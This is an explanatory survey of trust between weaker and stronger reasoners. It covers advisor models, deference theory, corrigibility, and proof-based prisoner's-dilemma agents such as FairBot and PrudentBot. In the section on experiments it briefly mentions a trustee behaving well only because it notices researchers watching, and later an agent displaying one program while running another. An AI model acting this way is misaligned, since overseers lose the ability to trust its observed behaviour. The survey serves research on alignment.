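# Trust and cooperation between AI systems of unequal reasoning strength

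## What it means for unequal reasoners to trust each other

In the theory of AI systems, the problem of trust between unequal reasoners is to determine when a weaker and a stronger reasoner each have good grounds to rely on the other or cooperate with it. Logicians, game theorists and complexity theorists have each studied parts of this problem. Since the arrival of large language models (programs trained on text that can answer questions and carry out tasks), researchers have also studied it by experiment.

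Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a commercial product in which a small language model, the executor, works through a task such as repairing a program and consults a larger model, the advisor, when it meets a decision it cannot settle. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Advisor tool*, the advisor reads the whole record of the work, but the executor receives only the text of the advice, without the reasoning behind it. The executor must therefore accept or reject a conclusion without seeing how the advisor reached it. The documentation suggests instructing the executor to give the advice serious weight, to depart from it if a step fails in practice or a source file contradicts a specific claim, and to ask again if the evidence already gathered points the other way. The suggested instructions also say that passing the executor's own test does not refute the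 advice, because the test may not check what the advice addresses.

Accepting advice improves results on average. In Anthropic's tests on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches, its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with the larger Claude Opus 4.6 as advisor. That average is little help in deciding whether to trust any single piece of advice.

The large model also has to trust the small one. The advisor has no tools, so it cannot open a file or run a test and depends on what the executor found and recorded. In a more common arrangement, a large model splits a job among small ones and must decide whether to use what they return. Redoing all of their work would defeat the purpose of delegating it.

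### Ways of being stronger

One reasoner can be stronger than another in the sense that it proves more theorems. In logic, this means that it proves everything the weaker one proves and at least one more theorem.

Two reasoners may run the same program and differ only in computing time. A reader's comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, applies this idea to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A person with enough paper and enough years could carry out every step of Deep Blue's calculation, so perhaps the machine is merely faster. To a trustor with a deadline, it hardly matters whether the other reasoner is better or merely faster, and extra time can change how a reasoner treats other people's answers. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that when a user pushed an answer on language models, they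 gave way in 11 of 310 conversations (3.5%) about hard puzzles they could reliably solve and in 114 of 321 (35.5%) about puzzles they could not solve. In a follow-up comparison, two models given the maximum amount of reasoning could check the answers themselves, and they did not adopt a pushed answer in any of their 548 and 648 conversations.

The same experiment distinguishes being right from being persuasive. A model with no verified answer of its own followed "the only party that sounds certain", and a party can sound certain without being good at puzzles.

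Knowledge also does not always match reasoning strength. An executor that has just read a file has information that a stronger advisor lacks, and a narrow tool may beat a general reasoner at one task and lose to it at the next. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) describes language-model agents that labeled items in a network with the help of a graph neural network, a specialized model that classifies items by their links. Agents built on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters agreed with the tool at least 96% of the time. The larger one lost more by agreeing because it had better alternatives that it did not use. The smallest agent, with 1.5 billion parameters, agreed only 60% of the time and lost accuracy where it disagreed. Stronger overall reasoning evidently does not ensure that an agent defers at the right times.

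Reasoning strength is how much a reasoner can prove, compute or judge correctly. One system can be better than another at one of these without being better at the rest, so we have to specify the ability when we call a system "stronger".

### Relying on an answer

Trust also has several meanings, and the plainest is taking someone's word. Philosophers have tried to state exactly when doing so is rational. The traditional principle, Reflection, requires a person who learns an expert's probabilities to adopt them outright. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why this fails for experts who doubt themselves. Suppose a candidate expert is 70% sure that its opinions are the expert ones. Anyone who supposes that they are must give that claim a probability of 100%, but Reflection requires 70%. No one can therefore satisfy Reflection in this case, even though people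 plainly can learn from experts who admit doubt.

Under their replacement, a reasoner defers to an expert if it prefers to make any decision with the expert's opinions instead of its own. They prove that this holds exactly when the reasoner expects the expert's estimates to be more accurate than its own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. It is also equivalent to the rule that if the reasoner learns that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least *t*, the reasoner's own estimate should be at least *t*. Deference can also be limited to certain questions. For example, a reasoner should defer to a weather forecaster only on decisions that depend on tomorrow's weather.

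The account lets the trustor combine the expert's opinions with the trustor's own goals, so it does not cover an expert that misreports its opinions or has different goals, a gap that matters for AI systems. It also leaves out the resources that checking takes, which are central to *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026). Chu and Huang wrote 324 simulated collaborations in which a language model makes three decisions in a row about whether to rely on an imperfect partner, test it, help it or take over. Because they specified every loss and probability, they could calculate the choice with the lowest expected loss at each step. GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally at all three steps in 96.9% of the scenarios, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 58.3%. In one scenario, six of the seven models accepted a loss of 0.30 to test a partner when the result would reduce the expected loss by only 0.046.

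A trustor can respond to evidence about its partner in the right direction and still rely on the partner too little. Chu and Huang also gave the models pairs of histories that differed in this evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 changed or kept its choice as the evidence required in all 36 pairs, but it picked the best action for both histories in only 86.1% of them. In a scenario about contracts, the best choice was the ordinary contract after the partner had succeeded and the moderate safeguard after it had failed. The model bought extra protection in the first case and even more in the second.

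### Cooperating in a game

In a game the trustor cares about what the other party will do, whether or not that party's opinions are accurate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the usual version the payoffs, with Row's first, are these:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
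| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row does better by defecting whatever Column does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if Column cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. Column is in the same position, so both defect and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both cooperated. A player is exploited when it cooperates and its opponent defects, and it then gets 0.

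Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They face the same problem and will reason alike, so they will make the same choice, and both do better by cooperating (3 each) than by defecting (1 each). Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". The argument is controversial even for equals, and its main premise fails for unequal players, since the stronger reasoner may well reach a different conclusion. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead assumes that the players are programs that can read each other's source code and act on what they can prove about it. Each player can then cooperate based on what it predicts the other will do, without assuming that they reason alike. This makes it possible to study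 what happens when one program can prove more than the other.

### Approving another agent's decisions

One party may also have to accept a series of choices that the other has yet to make. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define trust for this case in *Understanding Trust*. They consider two agents, each at the moment of a single decision, and call them the trustor and the trustee. The trustor trusts the trustee if it does not prefer to modify the trustee when given the opportunity. These terms also fit the other kinds of trust, where the trustor is the party that relies on the trustee.

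Under this definition, trust is relative to a stated set of possible modifications. Suppose an engineer would add an off switch to a program but would not change how it chooses moves. The engineer trusts the program relative to changes in how it chooses moves, but not relative to the addition of an off switch. The definition also describes the trustor's preference without requiring good reasons for it, so a trustor with poor judgment may be content with a bad trustee.

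Demski and colleagues list four pairings to which the idea applies:

- An AI system trusts another AI system, in particular its own later versions. It then has no motive to remove the safeguards it started with.
- An agent of any kind trusts an agent of any kind. Here trust serves as a test of rationality, because a decision rule that recommends replacing itself is in a sense inconsistent.
- A human trusts an AI system. This is a form of the alignment problem, the problem of building AI whose decisions people would have no cause to wish otherwise.
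- An AI system trusts a human. The system is content to let people act, including when they come to change it or shut it down, and does not try to steer them. Researchers call this corrigibility.

The last pairing fits badly with the account of Dorst and colleagues, because an AI system that expects to judge better than a person has no accuracy-based reason to defer to them. It needs some other reason to trust the person, such as their knowing more about what people want. Demski has since turned to a model closer to the human–AI case. *Abram Demski*, a profile on the site of the research mentoring program MATS, describes a model with two reasoners that have limited computing power, one representing human scientific progress and the other AI progress. The task is to find out when one should trust the other.

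### The Vingean principle

In *seeking collaborators*, a call for research partners, Demski writes that it is not at all realistic for a trustor to foresee each future decision it must approve, though such foresight would make approval easy. The reason is the Vingean principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about a character far more intelligent than himself. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot predict them all.

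The weaker player can still predict something about the stronger one. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows this with a thought experiment. Suppose a player assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but the forecast of the result is different. If Deep Blue makes a move the player thought unlikely, the player should expect to do worse, because the move is probably better than the player realized. If RandomBlue makes the same move, the player should expect to win sooner, because the move is probably a poor one. The player therefore believes that Deep Blue picks moves that lead to wins, a belief that no list of move probabilities contains.

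Trust in a stronger reasoner has to rest on its general properties. Competence alone is not enough, because the same skill that makes Deep Blue a good partner makes it a dangerous opponent. The weaker reasoner also needs grounds for a belief about what the stronger one is trying to achieve. Deep Blue's programmers had such grounds because they knew how it searched through possible games and compared positions.

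Theorists treat the principle as a constraint. Demski and colleagues require that a theorem about trust allow for a trustor that cannot tell in advance what the trustee will do. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares object that expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, does not reflect the principle. They turn to agents that use formal proofs. Such an agent can prove that every action its successor takes will meet some condition without listing the actions. This idea led to theorems about agents that approve their successors.

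The principle does not apply to small closed games such as tic-tac-toe, where the best play is common knowledge and no opponent can be unpredictably good. It also assumes a shortage of time, since someone with enough time could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and predict its moves. And it applies only when the trustor is the weaker reasoner. A stronger trustor may be able to predict a weaker trustee step by step, including its mistakes, if it devotes the computing time.

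### Formal theories and what they cannot prove

Agents that act on proofs need a formal theory to work in, which consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements. A proof is a finite chain of derivations that a machine can check. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, PA can also express claims such as "this program cooperates with that one". A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves only true statements.

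By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes PA and a computer program could list its axioms. The claim "PA is consistent" amounts to a claim about numbers, namely that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA's axioms. Mathematicians generally accept this claim, but if it is true, PA cannot prove it. A proof of PA's consistency must therefore use some assumption that PA lacks, but this is no reason to doubt PA.

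Adding the missing statement as an axiom produces a stronger theory, PA+1, which is PA together with "PA is consistent". PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either, so adding "PA+1 is consistent" gives PA+2, and so on. Barasz and colleagues use these theories to build their agents. One of their examples is DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but PA cannot prove that it contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so proving that PA leaves even one statement unproved would prove that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do. PA+1 can prove that PA contains no such proof, because it has the axiom that PA is consistent, and a consistent theory that proves DefectBot defects does not also prove that it cooperates. An agent that reasons in PA+1 can therefore rule out a conclusion by a PA agent that the PA agent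 cannot rule out for itself. Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's, governs what such agents can prove about their own cooperation.

Consistency is a weaker reason for trust than it sounds, because a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". That axiom would then be false, but a trustor that checked only for consistency would accept the theory.

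### What theorems, experiments and field observations can show

A theorem covers every agent that meets its assumptions, including agents that nobody could test or predict, so proof is attractive when the trustee is the stronger party. The remaining doubt is whether the assumptions hold. Barasz and colleagues show that certain programs never cooperate with a defector, provided that PA is sound and the programs really act on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares themselves thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behavior entirely on formal proofs, and Demski and colleagues write that theorems like theirs are still far from yielding significant practical advice.

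Chu and Huang could say which decisions were right because they had written the rules of each partner's behavior and given them to the models. Real partners come without such rules. Most experiments on trust also need questions whose answers the experimenters know, so they can only approximate the case in which the trustee knows better than anyone present. Experiments are good at showing that a method fails, but they measure particular systems, and a success is harder to extend to new ones. One reason, which Demski gives in an earlier MATS profile, is that intelligent agents can break an otherwise reliable pattern, often deliberately. For example, a trustee may behave well in an experiment because it has noticed that researchers are watching.

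Field observations come from systems in ordinary use, where the stakes are real and the tasks weren't chosen to suit a hypothesis. One well-documented case proves that a failure can happen, and it may be a kind of failure that no one had thought to test. Rates and causes are harder to establish, because no one holds the other conditions fixed or knows how many of the accepted answers were wrong. The record is also skewed when the trusting system is a weak reasoner, because it is least likely to report the errors it could not recognize.

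## Cooperation between programs that use different proof systems

Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each receives the other's source code before choosing. Neither can punish the other in a later round, so any trust has to come from reading the code. The simplest program that can cooperate safely is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It can't help unequal reasoners cooperate, because their code differs. Barasz and colleagues point out that even two CliqueBots would defect against each other if their programmers used different conventions for encoding programs as numbers.

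FairBot searches for a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The basic version searches proofs of any length. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that the opponent does too. FairBot is a modal agent, meaning that its choice depends only on which statements about its opponent's choices can be proved, not on how the opponent's code is written.

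### Löb's theorem and two FairBots

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate and neither is instructed to go first. The result is surprising because both searches for a proof seem bound to fail. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports putting a version of this problem to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists. At first, every one of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

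The proof uses Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. Here □φ stands for the arithmetical statement "PA proves φ". The theorem is that if PA proves □φ → φ (if PA proves φ, then φ), then PA proves φ. The same is true of any theory that includes PA and whose axioms a computer program could list.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and let T be PA plus the axiom "φ is false". T proves that PA does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. If PA does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to PA creates no contradiction, so T proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do this. "φ is false" therefore contradicts PA, so PA proves φ.

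For the two FairBots, let *A* be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. PA proves □*B* → *A* and □*A* → *B*, because these implications just describe the two programs.
2. If PA proves "*A* and *B*", it proves *A* and it proves *B*. By step 1, both programs then cooperate. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
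3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "*A* and *B*".
4. Each search therefore finds the proof it needs, and both programs cooperate.

### FairBots that search in different theories

Now let the first FairBot search for proofs in a theory T1 and the second in a theory T2, which may be much stronger. Barasz and colleagues remark that the two still cooperate if they have enough in common. There must be a theory S for which Löb's theorem holds, T1 and T2 must each prove everything that S proves, and S must be able to prove this fact about them. The argument then goes as follows, with *A* and *B* as before:

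1. S proves that if T1 proves *B*, then *A* is true, and that if T2 proves *A*, then *B* is true. Again this is only a description of the programs.
2. S proves that T1 and T2 prove whatever S proves.
3. Suppose S proves "*A* and *B*". By step 2, T1 proves *B* and T2 proves *A*, so by step 1 both programs cooperate. S can carry out this reasoning, so S proves that if it proves "*A* and *B*", then *A* and *B* are true.
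4. By Löb's theorem, S proves "*A* and *B*".
5. T1 and T2 prove it too, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

When a FairBot that uses PA plays against one that uses PA+100, PA itself can serve as S. The weaker FairBot only has to prove that its opponent will find a certain proof, and it can do so because every PA proof is also a PA+100 proof. The argument doesn't assume that the theorems of PA+100 are true, which matters because a theory cannot in general prove that a stronger one is sound. The stronger FairBot doesn't use its extra axioms, since the weaker one could have written the same proof.

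The shared theory has to be visible in the code. If the opponent's program lists its axioms and those of PA are among them, S can easily prove that T2 includes PA. If the program chose its axioms by an obscure calculation, S might be unable to prove this even though the theory is the same.

Two FairBots can cooperate even when their theories contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues give the example of one FairBot that uses PA+1, which adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, and another that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. Both theories include PA, and PA can prove that they do, so the FairBots cooperate whether or not PA is consistent.

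### Why soundness protects an agent and strength does not

The second FairBot in that example is nevertheless unsafe. Consider an opponent that searches all PA proofs for a contradiction, cooperates if there is one, and counts as defecting otherwise. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" proves that this opponent cooperates, because the extra axiom implies that the search will succeed. The FairBot finds this proof and cooperates. Since PA is consistent, the opponent defects and exploits the FairBot.

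A FairBot that uses plain PA defects against the same opponent, because PA is sound and so cannot prove the false statement that the opponent cooperates. Yet PA is the weaker theory, since the other adds a false axiom to it. PA+1 is also stronger than PA, but its additional axiom is true, so a FairBot that uses PA+1 is safe.

This exploit works only because the opponent's search never ends. If an opponent finishes its computation and defects, PA can prove that it defects by following the computation step by step, so no consistent theory that includes PA can prove that it cooperates. A consistent theory is therefore enough to protect FairBot against programs that always finish. Soundness is needed when opponents' choices can depend on endless searches, as they can in the basic version of the model.

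### PrudentBot and the use of a stronger theory

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. It scores 3 when it could safely have defected and scored 5. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, and they compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could have mutated into something worse but didn't. People don't feel obliged to repay such a virus by infecting their friends.

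PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second condition.

The second check needs the stronger theory because proof-based programs defect when they fail to find a proof. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. As in the earlier DefectBot example, PA+1 can prove that no such proof exists, but PA cannot. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would defect against every FairBot and its own copies.

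When the second check uses PA+1, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA can verify that PA+1 proves this, because the proof is finite and can be checked in PA. PrudentBot's choice then depends only on the first check, so it treats FairBot as another FairBot would, and Löb's theorem gives mutual cooperation as before. The same argument shows that PrudentBot cooperates with its own copies, since PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

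The first check alone prevents exploitation if PA is sound. A designer can therefore use a much stronger theory, such as PA+50, in the second check so that PrudentBot recognizes more partners without becoming easier to exploit.

A stronger theory can also help an agent cooperate with a partner that sets stricter conditions. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of programs called WaitFairBot, one for each number *K*. Each cooperates if PA+*K* is consistent and proves that its opponent cooperates. A FairBot that uses PA cannot prove that PA+*K* is consistent, so it defects, and WaitFairBot defects in return. A FairBot that uses PA+(*K*+1) has this consistency as an axiom, and the two cooperate. However, Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once *K* is large enough.

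### An agent with a weak theory and a strong theory

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent would treat a third program outside the game. An agent can avoid this by using two theories of different strength to examine the actual match. It first searches a weak theory W for a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects if it finds one. If W has no such proof, it searches a strong theory for a proof of the same statement, and cooperates only if it finds one.

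The agent is designed to exploit opponents whose cooperation is obvious and to cooperate with those whose cooperation takes more reasoning to establish. CooperateBot's cooperation has a trivial proof in W, so the agent defects against it. No one can exploit the agent if its strong theory is sound. Two copies cooperate with each other when W is PA and the strong theory is PA+1. Each copy cooperates only if its own weak search fails, which PA cannot prove. PA+1 can prove this, and the copies then behave like two FairBots that use PA+1.

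Against a FairBot that uses PA, however, the same agent ends up in mutual defection:

1. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the agent cooperates.
2. The agent cooperates only if PA does not prove that FairBot cooperates. A PA proof of the agent's cooperation would therefore also show that PA leaves at least one statement unproved.
3. That would amount to a PA proof of PA's consistency, which does not exist if PA is consistent. FairBot's search fails, and FairBot defects.
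4. The agent's strong theory is sound, so it does not prove that FairBot cooperates. The agent defects as well.

Both get 1, whereas two FairBots would have got 3 each. A FairBot that used a stronger theory, such as PA+1, would do no better. If PA+1 were inconsistent, the FairBot would find a proof that the agent cooperates, and would cooperate. PA could confirm this by checking the finished search, so the agent would defect. A PA+1 proof that the agent cooperates would therefore imply that PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 cannot prove. The same argument applies to PA+2 and every theory above it.

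The problem is that the agent cooperates only after one of its searches has failed. In the FairBot proofs, each program cooperates when its search succeeds, and any theory that includes PA can confirm a success by checking the proof.

A theorem of Barasz and colleagues shows that the difficulty is more general. If a modal agent considers only how its opponent acts toward it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then the agent also cooperates with CooperateBot. This is because FairBot will find the proof of the agent's cooperation, so PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent. The agent therefore cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. PrudentBot can, because it also checks how its opponent acts toward DefectBot.

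### Searches of limited length

A real program has to stop searching eventually. Critch studies a version of FairBot that considers only proofs of at most *k* characters and defects if none shows that its opponent cooperates. He needed a bounded form of Löb's theorem to analyze it. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". Suppose a theory proves, for every *k*, that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. If *f* grows fast enough, the theory proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. Two FairBots with the same limit therefore cooperate if the limit is large enough.

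Critch also covers unequal limits. Suppose two programs each cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other cooperates, one with limit *m* and the other with limit *n*. They both cooperate if *m* and *n* exceed a common threshold, even if one limit is a trillion times the other. Each program must also search somewhat further when its opponent's code is longer, because a proof about an opponent has to mention that opponent's limit. Writing the limit takes few symbols, only 30 binary digits for a limit of a billion.

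A weaker program can prove that a stronger one will cooperate, and it doesn't have to repeat the stronger program's search to do so, because a general argument about the search can be far shorter than the search itself.

The size of the threshold is still unknown. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists the question among the field's open problems and asks for an explicit number for one specific proof system. Levine also refers to a "repaired" version of the cooperation argument, so the original proof warrants some caution.

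Below the threshold, the result depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. FairBot defects, so a weak reasoner with this default misses opportunities to cooperate. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies the opposite design, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that the opponent defects. A weak reasoner with this default can be exploited. For example, with a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot cannot write down a proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

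Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that FairBot exploits CupodBot whenever the two have the same search limit, however large it is. FairBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that FairBot defects. In the theory that Duclaux and colleagues use, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap turns one program's search into the other's, so the two searches succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though FairBot had proved that it cooperates, which is impossible because FairBot's theory is sound. Both searches therefore fail, and the programs take their default actions: FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Two CupodBots with large enough limits both defect, by the same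 argument that shows two FairBots cooperate.

Limits also create a new problem for PrudentBot, which must establish that an opponent's search fails. A search for a proof of at most *k* symbols can fail without any proof of at most *k* symbols showing that it fails. Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that searches for a proof of at most *k* symbols that it will defect against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So the search fails and the program defects, but no proof within the limit shows that it defects.

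When searches are unlimited, PrudentBot solves this problem by moving from PA to PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues observe that with limited searches there is no stronger theory to move to, "only a larger budget". For each number *n*, their version of PA can prove that none of its proofs of at most *n* symbols leads to a contradiction, since this is a finite check. But whether it can prove this in about *n* symbols is an open question. If PrudentBot has the same limit for both checks, it cooperates with its own copies and with FairBot only if the proofs it needs fit within that limit, and otherwise all of them defect.

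### Partners that simulate instead of proving

Some programs predict their opponent by running its code. If two programs did only this, each would run the other forever. Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε and otherwise running its opponent and copying the result. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright, and the others copy it.

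Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that this simulator also cooperates with the proof-based FairBot. If FairBot cooperates, the simulator cooperates too, either by chance or by copying. If PA proves that the simulator cooperates, FairBot cooperates. PA therefore proves that if the simulator's cooperation is provable in PA, then the simulator cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the simulator cooperates, so both programs cooperate. The simulator needs no theory of arithmetic, so only FairBot reasons by formal proof.

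The simulator cooperates with probability ε even against DefectBot, so Oesterheld gives PrudentBot a threshold θ and has it accept an opponent that provably defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If ε is 0.1, PrudentBot and the simulator cooperate when θ is at most 0.9. With a higher threshold, PrudentBot defects, and the simulator then cooperates only 10% of the time.

Simulation suits a stronger reasoner better than a weaker one. To copy its opponent's choice, the simulator has to run the opponent's whole computation, which takes at least as much work as the opponent does. A program with much less computing time than its opponent cannot do this, though it may still find a short proof of what the opponent will choose.

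### Checking the results by computer

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, and in 2026 researchers began to verify them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* covers nine programs with limited searches and proves the outcome of each of their 45 pairings, including each program's match with its own copy. The researchers wrote these proofs by hand, then built an automated system that turns descriptions of strategies into verified theorems. The system proved 40 of the 45 results again without help.

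Duclaux and colleagues extended the method to twelve programs and 78 pairs. They determined the outcome of 69 pairs, and the other nine depend on the open question about short consistency proofs. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean, but this does not affect the proofs' reliability, because Lean checks each one. More than half of the code proves a fact that earlier work had assumed and that the bounded form of Löb's theorem depends on: if a statement has a short proof, then a reasonably short proof shows that it has one.

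Duclaux and colleagues also found an error in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. That paper describes a program that defects if it proves that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection, and gives an example in which the program cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that, with a large enough limit, the program defects against every opponent. If it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, you defect", it defects, and the statement is then trivially true because the program does not cooperate. Since a proof of the statement would make it true, Löb's theorem implies that a proof exists.

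These checks only partly cover unequal reasoners. The programs in the library differ in how they use proofs and simulations, but all proof-based programs in a match search for proofs in the same theory and have the same limit. The results for different theories and unequal limits still depend on the arguments of Barasz and colleagues and of Critch.

### What the model idealizes

Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" when asked whether intelligent and rational agents will therefore cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. They consider the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of the model. An opponent that could display one program and run another would defeat every agent described here.

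Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about each other. They prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the opponent observes, the only stable outcomes in which each player settles on one program are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual defection. Testing an opponent on sample inputs has this problem, since the opponent can behave differently on any other input.

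In their experiments, each of eight programs received probabilities for which of the eight it was facing, and cooperated if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with was high enough. When programs required a total of 80%, full cooperation was stable only if the information removed at least 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. When they required certainty, it was stable only with complete information. These thresholds assume one particular outcome for the undecided matches. Under the other outcome, cooperation can also be stable in some ranges with less information. FairBot also loses its guarantee when information is partial, because it may prove that the likely opponents cooperate and then face one that does not.

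The model also requires exact proofs about the opponent's choice. Such proofs are feasible for programs a few lines long, but Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a wide gap between those programs and large neural networks. An agent that meets an unfamiliar program may need some confidence about what it will do before having any proof. Levine suggests logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or refuted. Its probabilities work like market prices, set so that no trader with limited computing power and limited risk can make unlimited profits from them. An agent could use logical induction to estimate how likely its opponent is to cooperate and revise the estimate as it proves more, but would lose FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

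Finally, the searches are impractically long. For a program that tries every proof of up to *k* characters, the number of candidates grows exponentially with *k*, and the proofs it needs may run to many pages. Duclaux and colleagues obtained their outcomes by proving what each proof-based program would do if it had time to finish, not by running the programs.

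## What a stronger theory can prove about a weaker one, and the reverse

FairBot needs to prove only that its opponent will cooperate. An agent that delegates a long task has to accept conclusions the other reasoner has not reached yet, and it may never see the proofs. It therefore needs grounds to approve the other's reasoning in general.

Logicians express this kind of approval of a theory T with a reflection principle, which states that whatever T proves is true. PA cannot define truth for all of its own statements, so the usual version, called local reflection, is a list with one entry for each statement φ, "if T proves φ, then φ". The entry for 0 = 1 amounts to saying that T is consistent, so reflection implies consistency but is stronger. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, also describes two stronger versions. Uniform reflection adds that if T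 proves φ(*n*) for each number *n* separately, then φ(*n*) holds for every *n*. Global reflection states in one sentence that all of T's theorems are true, which requires adding a concept of truth to the language.

### Why no consistent theory proves its own reflection principle

By Löb's theorem, a theory that includes Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove a statement of the form "if this theory proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ, and then the statement is of no use. A theory that proved all such statements about itself would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

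Halbach gives a more elementary proof that a consistent theory S cannot prove the whole list. The proof uses a statement γ that S proves equivalent to "S does not prove γ".

1. Suppose S proves the entry for γ: if S proves γ, then γ.
2. Because of what γ means, S also proves that if S proves γ, then γ is false. Together these imply that S does not prove γ, so S proves that it does not prove γ.
3. That statement is equivalent to γ, so S proves γ.
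4. S can check its own finished proof, so it also proves that it proves γ. This contradicts step 2.

The argument requires little more than the ability to check finished proofs, so an agent cannot avoid it by choosing different axioms of similar power. A theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway because, as the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that it is consistent.

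### What PA and PA+1 can prove about each other

PA has infinitely many axioms, but each proof uses only finitely many of them. For any finite set F of these axioms and any statement φ, PA proves "if F proves φ, then φ". So PA proves each of its finite parts sound, one part at a time. It cannot prove the single statement that all of them are consistent. Any contradiction in PA would come from some finite part, so that statement would imply that PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

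PA+1 has the axiom that PA is consistent, so for every universal claim φ it proves "if PA proves φ, then φ". A universal claim states that every number has some property that a finite computation can check, for example that a control program never opens a certain valve. Suppose PA proved this claim and it was false. The valve would open at some step, and PA could prove that by following the program up to that step. PA would then be inconsistent, which contradicts the axiom. PA+1 can prove each step of this argument.

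The argument fails for claims that something will eventually happen, because no finite computation can refute such a claim when it is false. For example, "PA is inconsistent" means that a search through all PA proofs will eventually find a contradiction. PA+1 proves that this claim is false but cannot prove that PA doesn't prove it. If PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency, then PA remains consistent when "PA is consistent" is added as an axiom. The result is PA+1, which cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that uses PA+1 can therefore rely on a PA agent's proof that the valve will never open, but has no general guarantee that a PA agent's proof that the valve will eventually open is correct.

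PA+2 can prove this entry but not a similar one, and for every later theory in the series there is also a similar entry it cannot prove. PA plus the full local reflection list for PA proves that PA+1, PA+2 and all the others are consistent, so none of them can prove the whole list.

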